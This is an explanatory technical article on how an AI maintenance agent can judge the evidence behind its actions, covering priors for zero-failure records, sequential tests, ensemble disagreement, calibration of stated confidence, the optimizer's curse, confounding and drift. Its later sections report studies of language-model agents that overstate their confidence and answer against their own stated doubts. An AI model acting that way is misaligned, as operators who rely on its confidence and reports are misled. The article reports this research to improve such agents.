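According to *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, beta priors with a and b equal and at most 1 can put the upper limit on the failure rate after 20 trials without a failure anywhere between almost zero and 13.3 percent. These priors give half their weight to failure rates above 50 percent, but few people would believe that a routine restart fails that often.

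The paper's example is the newborn daughter of one of its authors, the first baby to test positive for a metabolic disorder after about 13,000 correct negative results. The chance that she had the disorder came to 1.8 percent using the upper limit on the false alarm rate, and 5.3 percent using the expected rate under a prior based on medical advice. The authors preferred the expected rate because they wanted the chance of a false alarm in one particular case. They would use the whole distribution to decide whether to run more tests.

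Often a designer can defend only part of a prior. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) considers an assessor who states only how likely the failure rate is to lie in certain ranges. Many priors fit such a statement, and the paper derives the one that gives the lowest chance of future failure-free operation. Suppose the designer is 90 percent sure that restarts fail at most 1 percent of the time. The worst-case chance that the next restart fails is 10.9 percent before any restarts and 1.2 percent after 20 restarts without a failure. If the designer is only 50 percent sure, the worst-case chance after those 20 restarts is 2.3 percent.

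In the 90 percent case, the worst prior puts the remaining tenth of its weight on a failure rate of about 6 percent, which is high enough to do damage but which a run of 20 clean restarts doesn't rule out. The worst prior for the next restart may not be the worst for the next hundred, so the agent has to repeat the calculation for each claim. Salako and Muhammad also caution that small departures from independence can change such results considerably.

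### Testing whether one action beats another

The agent doesn't need an accurate estimate for every action if it only has to pick the best one. Suppose it could go back to the previous version of the software instead of restarting, and going back has failed in 10 of 20 attempts. The failure rate for restarts could be 13 percent, and the rate for going back could be anywhere from 30 to 70 percent. But with uniform priors, the probability that restarting has the higher failure rate is less than 1 in 10,000. If going back had failed in 2 of 20 attempts, that probability would be about 12 percent, and the agent would have to decide whether the difference was worth more trials.

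The number of trials needed depends on how large the spread of outcomes is relative to the gap between the averages. If two actions both have a standard deviation of 12 seconds and their averages are one second apart, it takes 1,152 trials of each before the gap is twice its standard error. But few users would notice a one-second difference, so the agent can pick either action. If the averages are 20 seconds apart, the same formula gives three trials of each, and the agent needs more only to reach the minimum count.

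*Adaptive Sampling using POMDPs with Domain-Specific Considerations* (Salhotra, Denniston and colleagues, 2021) applies such a test to an underwater robot that chooses where to sample a lake for chlorophyll. Before each move, the robot simulates many possible routes. Normally it makes only the first move of the best route and then plans again from scratch, which takes a lot of computation. Under the new rule, it makes the next planned move without replanning if the significance test distinguishes the best action from the runner-up.

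The test is Welch's t-test, which divides the difference between the two average rewards by its standard error, √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂). The robot continues without replanning if equally good actions would produce a difference this large less than 5 percent of the time. A difference can miss this threshold because there were too few simulations or because the averages are too close. In five runs per method, the robot collected about as much reward as one that replanned after every move, and needed far fewer simulations. Raising the threshold to 10 percent saved slightly more simulations, but Salhotra and colleagues judged it too risky for complex environments.

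The test has weaknesses that matter more for a payment system than for the lake robot. It assumes that rewards follow a bell curve, and with so few simulations, a method without that assumption hardly ever reached the confidence needed to continue. The rewards also come from the robot's own model, so the test measures noise in the simulations and can't detect errors in the model. And if two actions are equally good, the robot will usually replan, although either would do.

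Checking the data repeatedly makes such a test unreliable, as it does an ordinary confidence interval. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, note that robotics researchers often compare two policies on 10 to 60 trials each. They propose a test, STEP, that allows a decision after every pair of trials. If the evidence is still weak after all the planned trials, the test ends without a decision.

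A later method, N-SCORE, extends this to outcomes with partial credit. In *Beyond Binary Success*, Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026) score each trial between 0 and 1 and keep a running product that starts at 1. After each pair of trials, they multiply it by 1 + ξ(new score − old score), where ξ is a number between 0 and 1 chosen from earlier trials only. If the new policy is no better, the product doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. Reaching 20 is therefore significant evidence at the 5 percent level that the new policy is better, however often anyone checks the product.

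Suppose ξ stays at 0.5 and the maintenance agent compares restarts, which never fail, with going back a version, which fails half the time. Each pair in which only the restart works multiplies the product by 1.5, and a tie leaves it unchanged. Eight such pairs are enough, so the agent needs about 16 pairs in total. On data from more than 6,500 robot trials, N-SCORE needed up to 70 percent fewer trials than tests with a fixed sample size, and up to 50 percent fewer than sequential tests that record only success or failure. An agent that records how long each restart took, or how much of the service came back, could save trials in the same way.

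### Should a wider spread count against an action?

If two actions have the same observed average, it isn't obvious that the agent should prefer the steadier one, because the erratic action's average is as likely to be too pessimistic as too optimistic. Maurer and Pontil raise this objection themselves, and answer that when an agent picks the best of several averages, an erratic action can win by chance. Suppose one action always takes 60 seconds, while another has a 55 percent chance of taking 120 seconds and otherwise takes no time. The steady action is faster on average, but after 20 trials of each, there is a 25 percent chance that the erratic one looks faster.

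They therefore add a multiple of the standard error to each average loss before choosing. In a simulation with 500 options, adding 2.5 standard errors gave consistently but only slightly better choices than comparing plain averages. The method does worse when the better options also have more variable outcomes. It also steers the agent away from actions it has rarely tried, whereas many exploration methods use confidence bounds to seek such actions out.

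### Stopping when the best policy no longer changes

When an agent has to choose a whole sequence of actions, small errors add up. Brunskill's *How Close is Close Enough?* uses a bound on how far errors in the estimated transition probabilities can shift an action's value, the total discounted reward that follows it. With a discount factor of 0.95, the bound multiplies the error by 380. Fixing a tolerance for these values in advance can therefore require an enormous number of samples, even if a rough estimate would lead to the same choices.

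Her algorithm tries every state-action pair a few times, calculates how far off the values could be, and checks whether errors of that size could change the best policy. If so, it collects more samples; otherwise, it stops exploring. It also stops once the possible error is below a minimum the user cares about, so that it doesn't keep trying to separate two nearly equal actions.

In a test problem with nine states and two actions, the algorithm stopped at 100,000 samples per state-action pair, when the values could still be off by about 0.15. A tolerance of 0.01 chosen beforehand would have required more than a million samples per pair. Brunskill set δ, the allowed probability of failure, to 0.5 in this test, so the algorithm is guaranteed to find the best policy with 100,000 samples per pair only with a probability of 50%.

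In another experiment, the best policy stopped changing after 100 samples, although the theory called for more than a million. Agents often do well with far less data than the bounds require, but an agent can't tell from a stable policy alone that it has enough. The learner in the navigation problem never changed its path after the first trip, even though a better one was available throughout. Brunskill's rule guards against this by requiring the agent to try every action and check other values that are still consistent with the data.

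## Estimates that come from neural networks: disagreement, long predictions and stated confidence

A sample threshold is useful only if the agent meets the same situation many times, but a real service is rarely in exactly the same state twice. Suppose the maintenance agent takes ten measurements before each restart, such as memory use, traffic and the number of open connections, and rounds each to one of ten levels. After 20 restarts, it has seen at most 20 of the ten billion possible states, so the count is zero for nearly every state it meets.

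Coarser rounding would raise the counts again, but it would also group quiet nights with busy noons. Many agents instead use a neural network, a function with many adjustable weights. Training changes the weights until the function's outputs fit the recorded cases. The network can then make predictions for states it has never seen by generalizing from similar ones. But it also makes predictions for states unlike anything in the records, and the two kinds of prediction look the same.

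The designer therefore needs a substitute for the count. The designer can train several networks and measure how much their predictions differ or, if the agent is a language model, prompt it for a confidence estimate.

### Disagreement between networks

An ensemble is a group of networks that all predict the same quantity. Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2026) describe a common design in *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful*. Each network learns from its own random sample of the records, in which some cases appear twice and others not at all, and predicts a bell curve with an average and a standard deviation. The standard deviation is the network's estimate of the noise, while differences between the networks' averages indicate uncertainty from lack of data.

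Here is what five networks might predict for the duration of three restarts, in seconds:

| Restart | Predicted averages | Noise (standard deviation within each prediction) | Disagreement (standard deviation of the averages) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, at night | 39, 40, 40, 40, 41 | 4 | 0.6 |
| Plain, at noon | 35, 45, 60, 70, 90 | 4 | 19 |
| Cache-filling, at night | 59, 60, 60, 60, 61 | 40 | 0.6 |

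The agent can't precisely predict how long the noon restart or the cache-filling restart will take. More observations would help with the noon restart, because the networks disagree about its average duration, but they would hardly help with the cache-filling restart, because the networks already agree on its average.

An agent that makes thousands of predictions needs to calculate disagreement quickly. In *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself*, Frauenknecht, Eisele and colleagues (2024) compare the bell curves in pairs, using a distance with a simple formula. If two networks predict the same standard deviation s and averages that are d apart, the distance is d²/(8s²). A gap of ten seconds gives 0.78 when s is 4 seconds, but less than 0.01 when s is 40 seconds. A designer who needs the average to within ten seconds, regardless of the noise, should therefore compare the averages directly.

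A simulated pendulum, whose true motion can be calculated, illustrates the idea. The training data followed a spiral through the pendulum's possible states. Near the spiral, the networks' predictions were accurate and similar to each other. Farther away, they were less accurate and differed more.

The networks in an ensemble can agree and still be wrong. As a simpler example, suppose five straight lines predict how long a restart will take from the load on the service. All the records come from loads between zero and 50 percent, where restarts take 40 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 4 seconds. If each line is fitted to its own sample of 200 restarts, their predictions for full load will have a standard deviation of only about 1.5 seconds. If restarts at full load actually take two minutes, all five lines are wrong by about 80 seconds. With 2,000 restarts per sample, the standard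 deviation would fall to about half a second, but the lines would be just as wrong.

Neural networks are more flexible than straight-line models, so their predictions are more likely to diverge from one another outside their training data. But they can still share an error if they have the same design and learn from the same records. The 2024 paper assumes that each network is flexible enough to represent the true behavior. *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2025) also assumes that the networks share no substantial error wherever the agent relies on them. It supports this assumption with simulations, where predictions can be compared with the truth.

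The designer of the maintenance agent can run a similar test by keeping some recorded restarts out of training and checking whether the networks were most wrong on those restarts where they disagreed most. If the records contain no restarts at full load, this test can't reveal errors in predictions about them.

### Predictions over several steps

A restart may be one step in a longer plan. The agent might redirect traffic, stop the service, clear its temporary files, start it again and gradually let the traffic back in. If a plan has ten steps and each prediction is independently right 95 percent of the time, the chance that all ten are right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent. To raise that chance to 95 percent, each prediction would have to be right about 99.5 percent of the time.

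Errors may not be independent, though. If the same unusual cases cause the errors at every step, all ten predictions could be right nearly 95 percent of the time. But one error can also cause the next, because the model starts each new prediction from the state it predicted at the previous step. If that state is wrong, it may be unlike anything in the training data, which makes later predictions less reliable.

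In model-based reinforcement learning, an agent learns a model of its environment and then practices on sequences of events that the model generates. This reduces the need for real trials, but it is prone to model exploitation, because training favors actions with high predicted rewards, including those whose rewards the model overestimates. The same problem occurs when choosing the highest of many noisy averages, but here the agent searches through whole sequences of actions.

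Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, limited the effect of model errors by keeping the imagined sequences short. They first derived a bound on how much worse a policy could do in reality than in the model. Suppose each reward is between 0 and 1, the discount factor is 0.99, and the model's probabilities are off by at most one percentage point at each step. Even if the policy stays the same, the bound allows a shortfall of 198. The total discounted reward can't exceed 100, so the bound gives no useful guarantee for long sequences.

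Their method starts each imagined sequence from a state the agent really visited and continues it for a few steps. Taken literally, their first bound implies that the best length is zero steps, which means not using the model at all. But when they measured the model's errors under new policies, they found that models trained on more data generalized better than the bound assumed. A revised bound that accounts for this can justify short sequences.

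On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the method worked best when the length of its predictions gradually increased from one step to 15 during training, though a fixed length of one step kept much of the benefit. At 200 steps, the model was still accurate enough to use, but the agent learned less well than with shorter predictions. At 500, the predictions were too inaccurate for effective learning. On Ant, another simulated robot, the method needed 300,000 real steps to match what a leading method without a model achieved in 3 million.

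### Stopping a prediction when it becomes uncertain

A fixed schedule of lengths treats the model as equally accurate everywhere. The 2024 method, MACURA, instead ends an imagined sequence when the networks disagree by more than a set limit. For the maintenance agent, a sequence starting with a restart at night could run for many steps, while one starting with a restart at noon would end almost at once. Frauenknecht and colleagues report that, on a standard set of simulated robot tasks, MACURA learned from less data and reached better final performance than the leading methods of the same type.

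MACURA's theoretical guarantee requires the sequence to stop as soon as either the imagined events or the real ones would leave the region where the model is accurate. The agent can see only the imagined events, so the practical method assumes that the real ones stay close to them.

Small errors can also add up even if the networks nearly agree at every step. The 2025 method, Infoprop, therefore keeps a running total of the uncertainty as well as checking each step. It also corrects a fault in the usual way of generating sequences. The usual way picks one network at random for each step and draws an outcome from its bell curve, which treats disagreement between the networks as real variation. In the table above, this would make noon restarts seem to vary with a standard deviation of about 20 seconds, although every network predicts a standard deviation of 4 seconds.

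Infoprop combines the bell curves into one estimate of the real variation. It then asks how much the model's prediction reveals about the matching real outcome. If the noise has variance s² and the networks' averages have variance v, the variance that remains unexplained is

s²v/(s² + v).

For the night restart, this is about 2 percent of the noise variance, so the prediction corresponds closely to one real outcome. For the noon restart, it is 96 percent, so the prediction gives almost no information about how the real restart would deviate from its average. Infoprop converts this remaining uncertainty into a measure of lost information and ends the sequence if a single step loses too much or the total grows too large. Frauenknecht and colleagues report that, in simulated robot tasks, Infoprop performed as well as or better than comparable methods, with much longer sequences.

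The 2026 overview by Frauenknecht and colleagues also describes a test on a real robot, a small unicycle that falls over easily. The robot practiced mostly inside the learned model, and after 11 minutes of real driving it raced substantially better than with a conventional controller. In another application, the agent treated states where the model was uncertain as failures and learned to avoid them. It had about a hundredth as many failures during learning as agents trained with methods that only limit the expected number of failures. These results come from the methods' developers, and the second approach does not strictly guarantee safety.

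Language models can also predict what an action will do, which lets an agent screen actions before taking them. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such models, reports an accuracy of about 99 percent for single steps in structured text environments. If errors were independent, the chance of getting 50 steps in a row right would be only about 60 percent. For web pages, plain-language descriptions of what will change work about as well as more formal ones over a few steps, but their quality declines fastest as plans get longer.

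### Measuring a stated confidence

A language-model agent can also state how likely it thinks it is to succeed. The designer has to compare these estimates with actual outcomes to find out whether they are informative.

An agent is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match the observed frequencies. For example, if it states 80 percent confidence of success in each of 100 cases, it succeeds in about 80 of them. The expected calibration error measures how far an agent falls short of this. It is the average gap between mean confidence and success rate across groups of cases with similar confidence, weighted by group size.

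The Brier score is the average of (c − y)², where c is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Lower scores are better. If the true chance of success is p, the expected score is (c − p)² + p(1 − p), which is lowest when the agent states p. An agent with a 70 percent chance of success has an expected score of 0.21 if it states 70 percent and 0.30 if it states 100 percent.

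An agent also needs to tell good cases from bad ones. Suppose it handles 100 incidents, 50 in quiet periods and 50 in busy ones. It succeeds in 48 of the quiet cases and 32 of the busy ones. Three ways of stating confidence would score as follows:

| Stated confidence, quiet and busy | Calibration error | Brier score | Ranking score | Failure rate if it acts on the more confident half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
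| 80% and 80% | 0 | 0.160 | 0.50 | 20% |
| 96% and 64% | 0 | 0.134 | 0.75 | 4% |
| 99% and 89% | 0.14 | 0.166 | 0.75 | 4% |

The ranking score (AUROC) is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. An agent that always says 80 percent is perfectly calibrated here, but it can't use its confidence to choose which incidents to handle. The overconfident agent in the last row has a worse Brier score, but it can avoid most failures by acting only on the half of incidents where it is more confident.

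The last column is one point on a risk–coverage curve, which plots the error rate against the share of cases the agent acts on. All three agents fail in 20 percent of cases if they act on every case. A designer can use the curve to choose how many cases to hand to a person to lower the failure rate. But if the agent decides by a fixed rule, such as "restart when confidence exceeds 85 percent", calibration matters too. Under this rule, the agent in the last row would restart in busy periods, although 36 percent of those restarts fail.

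### How overconfident agents are

In the tests by Kaddour and colleagues, one model was far too confident about its finished software repairs. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) reports overconfidence during the work itself. Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, carried out household tasks in a text simulation and stated at each step the chance that the whole attempt would succeed. Its average confidence was 47.5 percent, but only 5.7 percent of the steps belonged to successful attempts.

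That comparison overstates the problem, because failed attempts contribute far more steps than successful ones. Twenty percent of the attempts succeeded. Over the first three steps of each attempt, the calibration error was 0.28, so the agent was still badly calibrated when a person could most easily have stepped in. In a separate test on 64 tasks, with the model's random sampling turned off, the agent stated a confidence of exactly 50 percent at the first step of every task.

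*KnowRL* (Kale and Dhami, 2025) cites a finding that even leading models misjudge what they can do in more than one in five cases. Its method has a model judge eight times whether a task is feasible, then rewards the model according to how many of the judgments agree. This has the same weakness as an ensemble, since a model that always judged tasks feasible would earn the full reward. The method still improved scores on an outside test of whether questions can be answered, from 56 to 63 out of 100 for one small model and from 62 to 68 for another.

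### Training confidence against the real outcome

Hathidara uses the eventual outcome as the training signal instead. The agent makes several attempts at each task and states its confidence at every step. Once an attempt has succeeded or failed, every step in it receives a reward of 1 − (c − y)², so the agent again does best by stating the true chance of success. This avoids judging whether each step was correct, which is hard when many routes lead to the same goal.

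The first experiments used recorded attempts in ALFWorld (household tasks), TextWorld (text games) and WebShop (a simulated online store). The table shows how well different signals ranked steps from successful attempts above steps from failed ones:

| Environment | Confidence before training | Confidence after training | Step number and output length alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.517 | 0.681 | 0.787 |
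| TextWorld | 0.578 | 0.722 | 0.855 |
| WebShop | 0.462 | 0.850 | 0.799 |

In two of the three environments, a simple formula that ignored the stated confidence did better than the trained agent. Failing attempts tend to run longer, so a high step number alone is a sign of failure. After correction for step number and output length, the trained agent's confidence still scored 0.626, 0.677 and 0.811, while the untrained agent's confidence was close to chance. Training therefore added information beyond step number and output length, though less than the raw scores suggest.

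Hathidara then trained the agent while it acted in ALFWorld, with six attempts per task and four versions of the reward. The calibration error over all steps fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, and the Brier score fell from 0.250 to between 0.044 and 0.054. Hathidara points out that much of the improvement comes from learning how rarely the agent succeeds. An agent that always stated 5.7 percent would have a Brier score of about 0.054.

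The more useful result concerns the 10 percent of early steps where the agent was most confident. Before training, 49 percent of these steps belonged to successful attempts, compared with 56 to 66 percent afterwards. A control agent trained only to state its confidence in the right format showed no such gain. Training improved the agents' predictions of success but not their completion rate, which stayed at about 20 percent of tasks.

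A confidence score can improve because the agent gets better at recognizing hard tasks or at noticing when an attempt is going wrong. To separate the two, Hathidara compared successful and failed attempts at the same task. In ALFWorld, training did not detectably improve the agent's ability to tell these attempts apart. The score improved because the agent recognized earlier which tasks it would fail. In TextWorld, the agent got better at telling attempts apart during the first three steps, but there was no improvement over the whole attempt.

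A maintenance agent with this training might recognize at the start that it can't fix a database problem, and call a person. Relying on its confidence to detect that a restart already under way is going badly would be less safe. The evidence is also limited to small models, and Hathidara trained each live ALFWorld version of the 7-billion-parameter agent only once. With a model twice the size, the ranking score rose only from 0.697 to 0.729. Even after training, the agents were overconfident when they stated their highest confidence, so a designer shouldn't assume that a stated confidence of 99 percent is safer than one of 90 percent.

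Another possible signal is how evenly the model spreads its probability over the next words it could write. Before training, this signal predicted success better than stated confidence did in all three environments. After training, its ranking scores fell to 0.399 in TextWorld and 0.430 in WebShop, which means the model was more certain of its wording on steps that led to failure. A designer who relies on such a signal has to test it again whenever the model changes.

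### When the agent ignores its own estimate

Even a good estimate is useless if it doesn't affect what the agent does. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (Sin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that gather evidence before answering a question. In one task, a red cylinder is under one of four cups, and the agent lifts two without finding it. It should then lift another, because a guess has only a 50 percent chance of being right. Before every action, the agent writes down the answers it considers possible, so the researchers could compare this stated belief with what it did next.

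Sin and colleagues tested three small models that can process images on puzzles and simulated robot tasks, and instructed them to answer only once they had enough evidence to identify the answer. On turns where the evidence was insufficient and the agent's own list still included several possibilities, the agents answered anyway 3 to 68 percent of the time, depending on the model and the set of tasks. A maintenance agent would be doing the same if it wrote that the cause could be a memory leak or a locked database, and then restarted the service as if it had ruled out the lock.

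Rewarding correct final answers doesn't fix this, because a lucky guess gets the same reward as an answer based on evidence. Two standard training methods that used this reward lowered average accuracy by 1 and 5 percentage points. Sin and colleagues instead used a simulator that encodes how the evidence relates to the hidden answer and can calculate the exact probability of each possible answer. Their training rewards the agent for continuing while several answers remain possible and for answering once the evidence is sufficient. In the example with the cups, a guess gets a heavy penalty even if it is right.

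After this training, the agents answered on only 0.1 to 2.2 percent of the turns where the evidence was insufficient and their lists named several possibilities. Their average accuracy rose from about 26 to 43 percent because they gathered more evidence before answering. Their lists were not consistently more accurate than before, and with the same amount of evidence, their answers were no more likely to be right.

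The study also tested rewarding only the accuracy of the list. One model trained this way scored 24.6 percent on the training puzzles, compared with 24.5 percent when it wrote a list without extra training. Its accuracy on the robot tasks fell from 34 to 20 percent. If an agent already writes down its doubts, training it to act on them may therefore help more than training it to state them more precisely.

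After this kind of training, the agents took more steps and failed to answer in about 10 percent of episodes, compared with about 1 percent before training for two of the three models. The method also needs a simulator that can calculate exact probabilities, which few real services have. But the agents' new behavior carried over to robot tasks that weren't part of the training and where no such calculation was available. One model's accuracy on those tasks rose from 28 to 61 percent.

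A simpler safeguard would be a separate program that reads the agent's list and blocks the restart while the list has more than one cause. That would prevent the agent from acting against its stated belief, but it wouldn't detect a list that has wrongly narrowed to a single cause. In the study's tabletop tasks, which include the cups, when a trained agent gave its final answer with only one possibility on its list, that possibility was wrong 43 percent of the time.

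## Why many observations can still mislead

A sample threshold or a variance test shows how far chance could have moved an estimate. Both assume that the observations are independent draws from the conditions in which the agent will act, and that nobody picked the action because its record looked good. If one of these assumptions fails, more observations may only narrow the interval around a wrong value.

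### Picking the action with the best record

Suppose the maintenance agent knows ten ways to deal with a slow service, each of which fails 5 percent of the time, and has tried each one 20 times. Each action has a 36 percent chance of having had no failures, so the chance that at least one of the ten has had none is 98.8 percent. If the agent picks restarting because restarting has never failed, it may have picked an action no better than the rest.

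The same thing happens with averages. Suppose ten actions all save the same amount of time, and each estimate has an independent error that follows a bell curve. Any one estimate is as likely to be too low as too high, but the highest of the ten is too high by an average of 1.54 standard errors, and the highest of 100 would be too high by 2.5. If the standard error is 5 seconds, the action with the highest of ten estimates will save, on average, nearly 8 seconds less than the agent predicts.

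Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, named this effect and argued that decision analysts didn't appreciate it enough. They simulated a choice among three options whose true values are equally spaced. The figures below come from their 2007 correction, which fixed a simulation error that had understated the effect.

| Gap between neighboring true values (standard errors) | Average overestimate of the chosen option (standard errors) | Chance of choosing the best option |
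|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

The overestimate is largest when the options are equally good, and then it doesn't matter which one the agent picks. The overestimate does harm when the agent compares the highest-rated option with an alternative outside that set, such as leaving the service alone or asking a person.

When the curse is present, chosen actions keep turning out worse than predicted, even though the predictions for all actions are right on average. A designer can check for it by trying all ten actions again and seeing whether the estimate for the chosen one drops. Dividing δ among the ten actions also helps, since it raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 13.9 to 23.3 percent for an action with 20 trials and no failures, but the estimate remains too favorable.

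To correct the estimate, Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian adjustment, which they describe as "disciplined skepticism". The agent moves each estimate towards a prior average, and moves it further if the estimate is noisier. If true values vary around the prior average m with standard deviation τ, an estimate x with standard error σ becomes

m + (x − m) τ²/(τ² + σ²).

Suppose repairs of this kind save 60 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 10 seconds between repairs. The agent estimates that one repair saves 80 seconds, with a standard error of 20, and that another saves 72 seconds, with a standard error of 5. Shrinking both estimates toward the average gives 64 seconds for the first repair and 69.6 for the second, so the agent should choose the second. If the prior is right, the adjusted estimate for the chosen repair is correct on average, even though the agent chose the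 repair with the highest adjusted estimate.

The agent can also estimate the prior from its estimates for all the actions, using a hierarchical model. According to the blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026), Smith and Winkler's paper uses one, and so does a similar paper from the following year that the post's author co-wrote. A simple version estimates the variance of the true values by subtracting the squared standard error from the variance of the estimates. If ten estimates have a standard deviation of 12 seconds and each has a standard error of 10, the true values have a standard deviation of about √(144 − 100), or 6.6 seconds, and the agent should keep only 31 percent of each estimate's distance from the average. If the ten actions have the same true value, the subtraction gives roughly zero, and all the estimates shrink to nearly the same number.

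Double estimation needs no prior. The agent splits its observations of each action into two halves, chooses the action that looks best in the first half, and takes that action's estimate from the second. A lucky run in the first half therefore does not inflate the estimate. But each half has only 10 of the 20 observations, so the standard error is 41 percent larger, and the agent is more likely to choose the wrong action.

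This matters most when an agent learns the values of whole sequences of actions. In Q-learning, a standard algorithm, the agent updates the value of a state-action pair using the reward it received plus the discounted value of the action with the highest estimate in the next state. Every update therefore uses a maximum of noisy estimates, and the overestimates spread from state to state. Double Q-learning, which Hado van Hasselt proposed in 2010, keeps two sets of estimates. To update one set, it uses that set to choose the next action but takes the action's value from the other. The resulting estimates can be too low, because the chosen action is sometimes not the best one.

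### Records of what other people did

If an agent learns from records of people's actions, those records also reflect why the people acted. Suppose operators dealt with 1,000 slow services. They checked each service's disk before deciding what to do and restarted only the services whose disk was healthy, but the records don't mention the disk.

| Disk | Incidents | Restarts in the log | Failures in the log | True failure rate of a restart |
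|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 800 | 800 | 8 | 1% |
| Damaged | 200 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| All | 1,000 | 800 | 8 | 10.8% |

The failure rate in the log is 1 percent, with a 95 percent upper limit of about 1.8 percent. But an agent that restarts every slow service will fail 10.8 percent of the time. A log with 80,000 restarts would lower the upper limit to about 1.1 percent, which is even further from 10.8 percent.

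This error is called confounding. The state of the disk affects both whether operators restart a service and whether the restart works. The clearest sign of confounding is that failures become more common after the agent takes over, but a designer can find an earlier sign in the log. In 200 incidents, operators chose not to restart a service that matched the ones they did restart on every recorded measurement. If the designer asked them why, they would probably mention the disk.

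Once the agent records each disk's state, it can estimate the failure rate separately for each state and weight those rates by how often each state occurs. Suppose the operators had also restarted 20 services with damaged disks, and ten of those restarts failed. The pooled failure rate would be 18 in 820, or 2.2 percent. The weighted rate is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 50% = 10.8 percent, which is correct as long as no other hidden factor influenced the operators. The agent could also restart only services with healthy disks, as the operators did.

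### An agent that treats its own choice as evidence

A language model is a sequence model, which predicts the next item in a sequence from the items before it. It can imitate an expert by predicting the expert's next action and then taking it. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) show in *Shaking the foundations* that such a model can wrongly treat its own action as evidence about the world, an error they call a delusion.

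In the paper's main example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box has the prize and always opens it. A model that learns from records of the expert, but not from what the expert knew, predicts that the opened box will always contain the prize, which is correct when the expert opens it. When the model has to open a box itself, it can only pick one at random, but it still predicts the prize with certainty whichever box it picks, even though the true chance is one half.

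An agent that learned from the operators' log could make the same mistake. The operators restarted only services with healthy disks, so after the agent chooses to restart a service, it may act as if the disk were healthy and immediately send full traffic back.

The error can also grow with experience. Ortega and colleagues consider five slot machines, of which the best pays out 75 percent of the time and each of the others 25 percent. Their imperfect expert plays the best machine 60 percent of the time and each of the others 10 percent. Suppose a model imitating the expert plays machine 3 and treats its own choice as if the expert had made it. The choice multiplies the odds that machine 3, rather than any other given machine, is the best by 0.6/0.1 = 6. If the machine doesn't pay out, the odds fall only by a factor of 3. So each time the model plays machine 3 and loses, these odds double.

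The paper shows three runs of 20 rounds for this model. In one run, the model played a poor machine 19 times and won five times in total. Across the last five rounds of each run, 15 in all, it played the best machine five times. A model that learned from the payouts but not from its own choices did so 14 times. Three runs is a small sample, but the calculation of the odds explains the difference.

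The remedy is to treat the agent's own action as an intervention, a choice that carries no information about what caused it. The agent's estimate of the probability that the disk is healthy should not change when it chooses to restart, only when it sees what the restart did. A designer can test this by asking the agent for its estimate before and after it commits to a restart, without giving it new information. If the estimate rises, the agent is counting its own choice as evidence.

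Collecting more demonstrations doesn't solve the problem in general. Even demonstrations of every possible sequence of events would leave out what the expert knew. Ortega and colleagues instead propose training with an expert who knows the hidden facts. At each step the agent acts, the expert states the right action, and the agent learns to predict that answer. If no such expert is available, the agent may be able to observe the hidden fact directly. Once it has read the state of the disk, it can't draw a false conclusion about the disk from its own choice. Ortega and colleagues expect the error to be negligible wherever observations are informative enough. Their evidence is mathematical, with small examples, so it doesn't show how often agents make this mistake in practice.

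### Observations that have gone out of date

Old observations can describe a version of a service that is no longer running. Suppose restarts failed 1 percent of the time until a software update raised the rate to 10 percent. After 180 restarts before the update and 20 after it, the agent will have seen about four failures on average. It will estimate the failure rate at about 2 percent, because 180 of its 200 observations come from the old version.

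After such a change, or drift, recent prediction errors tend to be in the same direction. A designer can check for this by comparing the last 20 outcomes with earlier ones, or by plotting the errors by date. The cause may be an update, growing traffic, or users who have adapted to the agent's restarts.

One remedy is for the agent to use only a window of its most recent observations, but the window's size limits how much the agent can learn. With a window of 50, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on the failure rate can't fall below 5.8 percent, even if the agent has seen no failures. Lowering that limit to 1 percent takes a window of 299 observations, which covers more than a year for a service that restarts five times a week.

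When a service changes gradually, averaging over more past observations reduces noise but includes more outdated data. Suppose each restart takes 0.1 seconds longer than the last, on top of random variation with a standard deviation of 4 seconds. The average of the last 200 restarts has a standard error of only 0.3 seconds, but it lags 10 seconds behind the current value. The average of the last five lags by only 0.3 seconds, but its standard error is 1.8 seconds. The total error is smallest when averaging about the last 15 restarts.

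Discounting by age is a smoother alternative. Each time the agent adds a new observation, it multiplies the weight of every old one by a number g, slightly below 1. However long the record gets, the average is never more precise than one from (1 + g)/(1 − g) equally weighted observations. That is 39 observations for g = 0.95 and 199 for g = 0.99.

With change detection, the agent keeps its whole record until a test detects a change, then discards it and begins a new one. Suppose the agent raises an alarm when two failures occur within 20 restarts. If the failure rate jumps from 1 to 10 percent, the alarm comes after about 22 restarts on average, but if the rate doubles to 2 percent, it takes about 207. If nothing changes, the agent still raises a false alarm about once every 675 restarts and needlessly discards a good record. After any alarm, it needs another 299 restarts without a failure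 to support the conclusion that the failure rate is below 1 percent.

*An Analysis of Abstracted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Starre, Loog and Oliehoek, 2022) mentions another approach, which is to assume a limit on how much the environment changes over time and widen the confidence intervals to allow for it. The designer has to know that limit, so for a software service it is often easier to record the version with each restart and begin a new count after every update. The old restarts can still serve as a prior with less weight, for example by counting 180 of them as 18.

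### Twenty restarts in one night

If the maintenance agent made all 20 restarts in one night, they shared the same traffic, the same software and perhaps the same lucky absence of a long-running job. The effective sample size is the number of independent observations that would give an equally precise average. For n restarts with m on each night, it is

n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between two restarts on the same night. If ρ is 0, they are independent, and if it is 1, they always have the same outcome.

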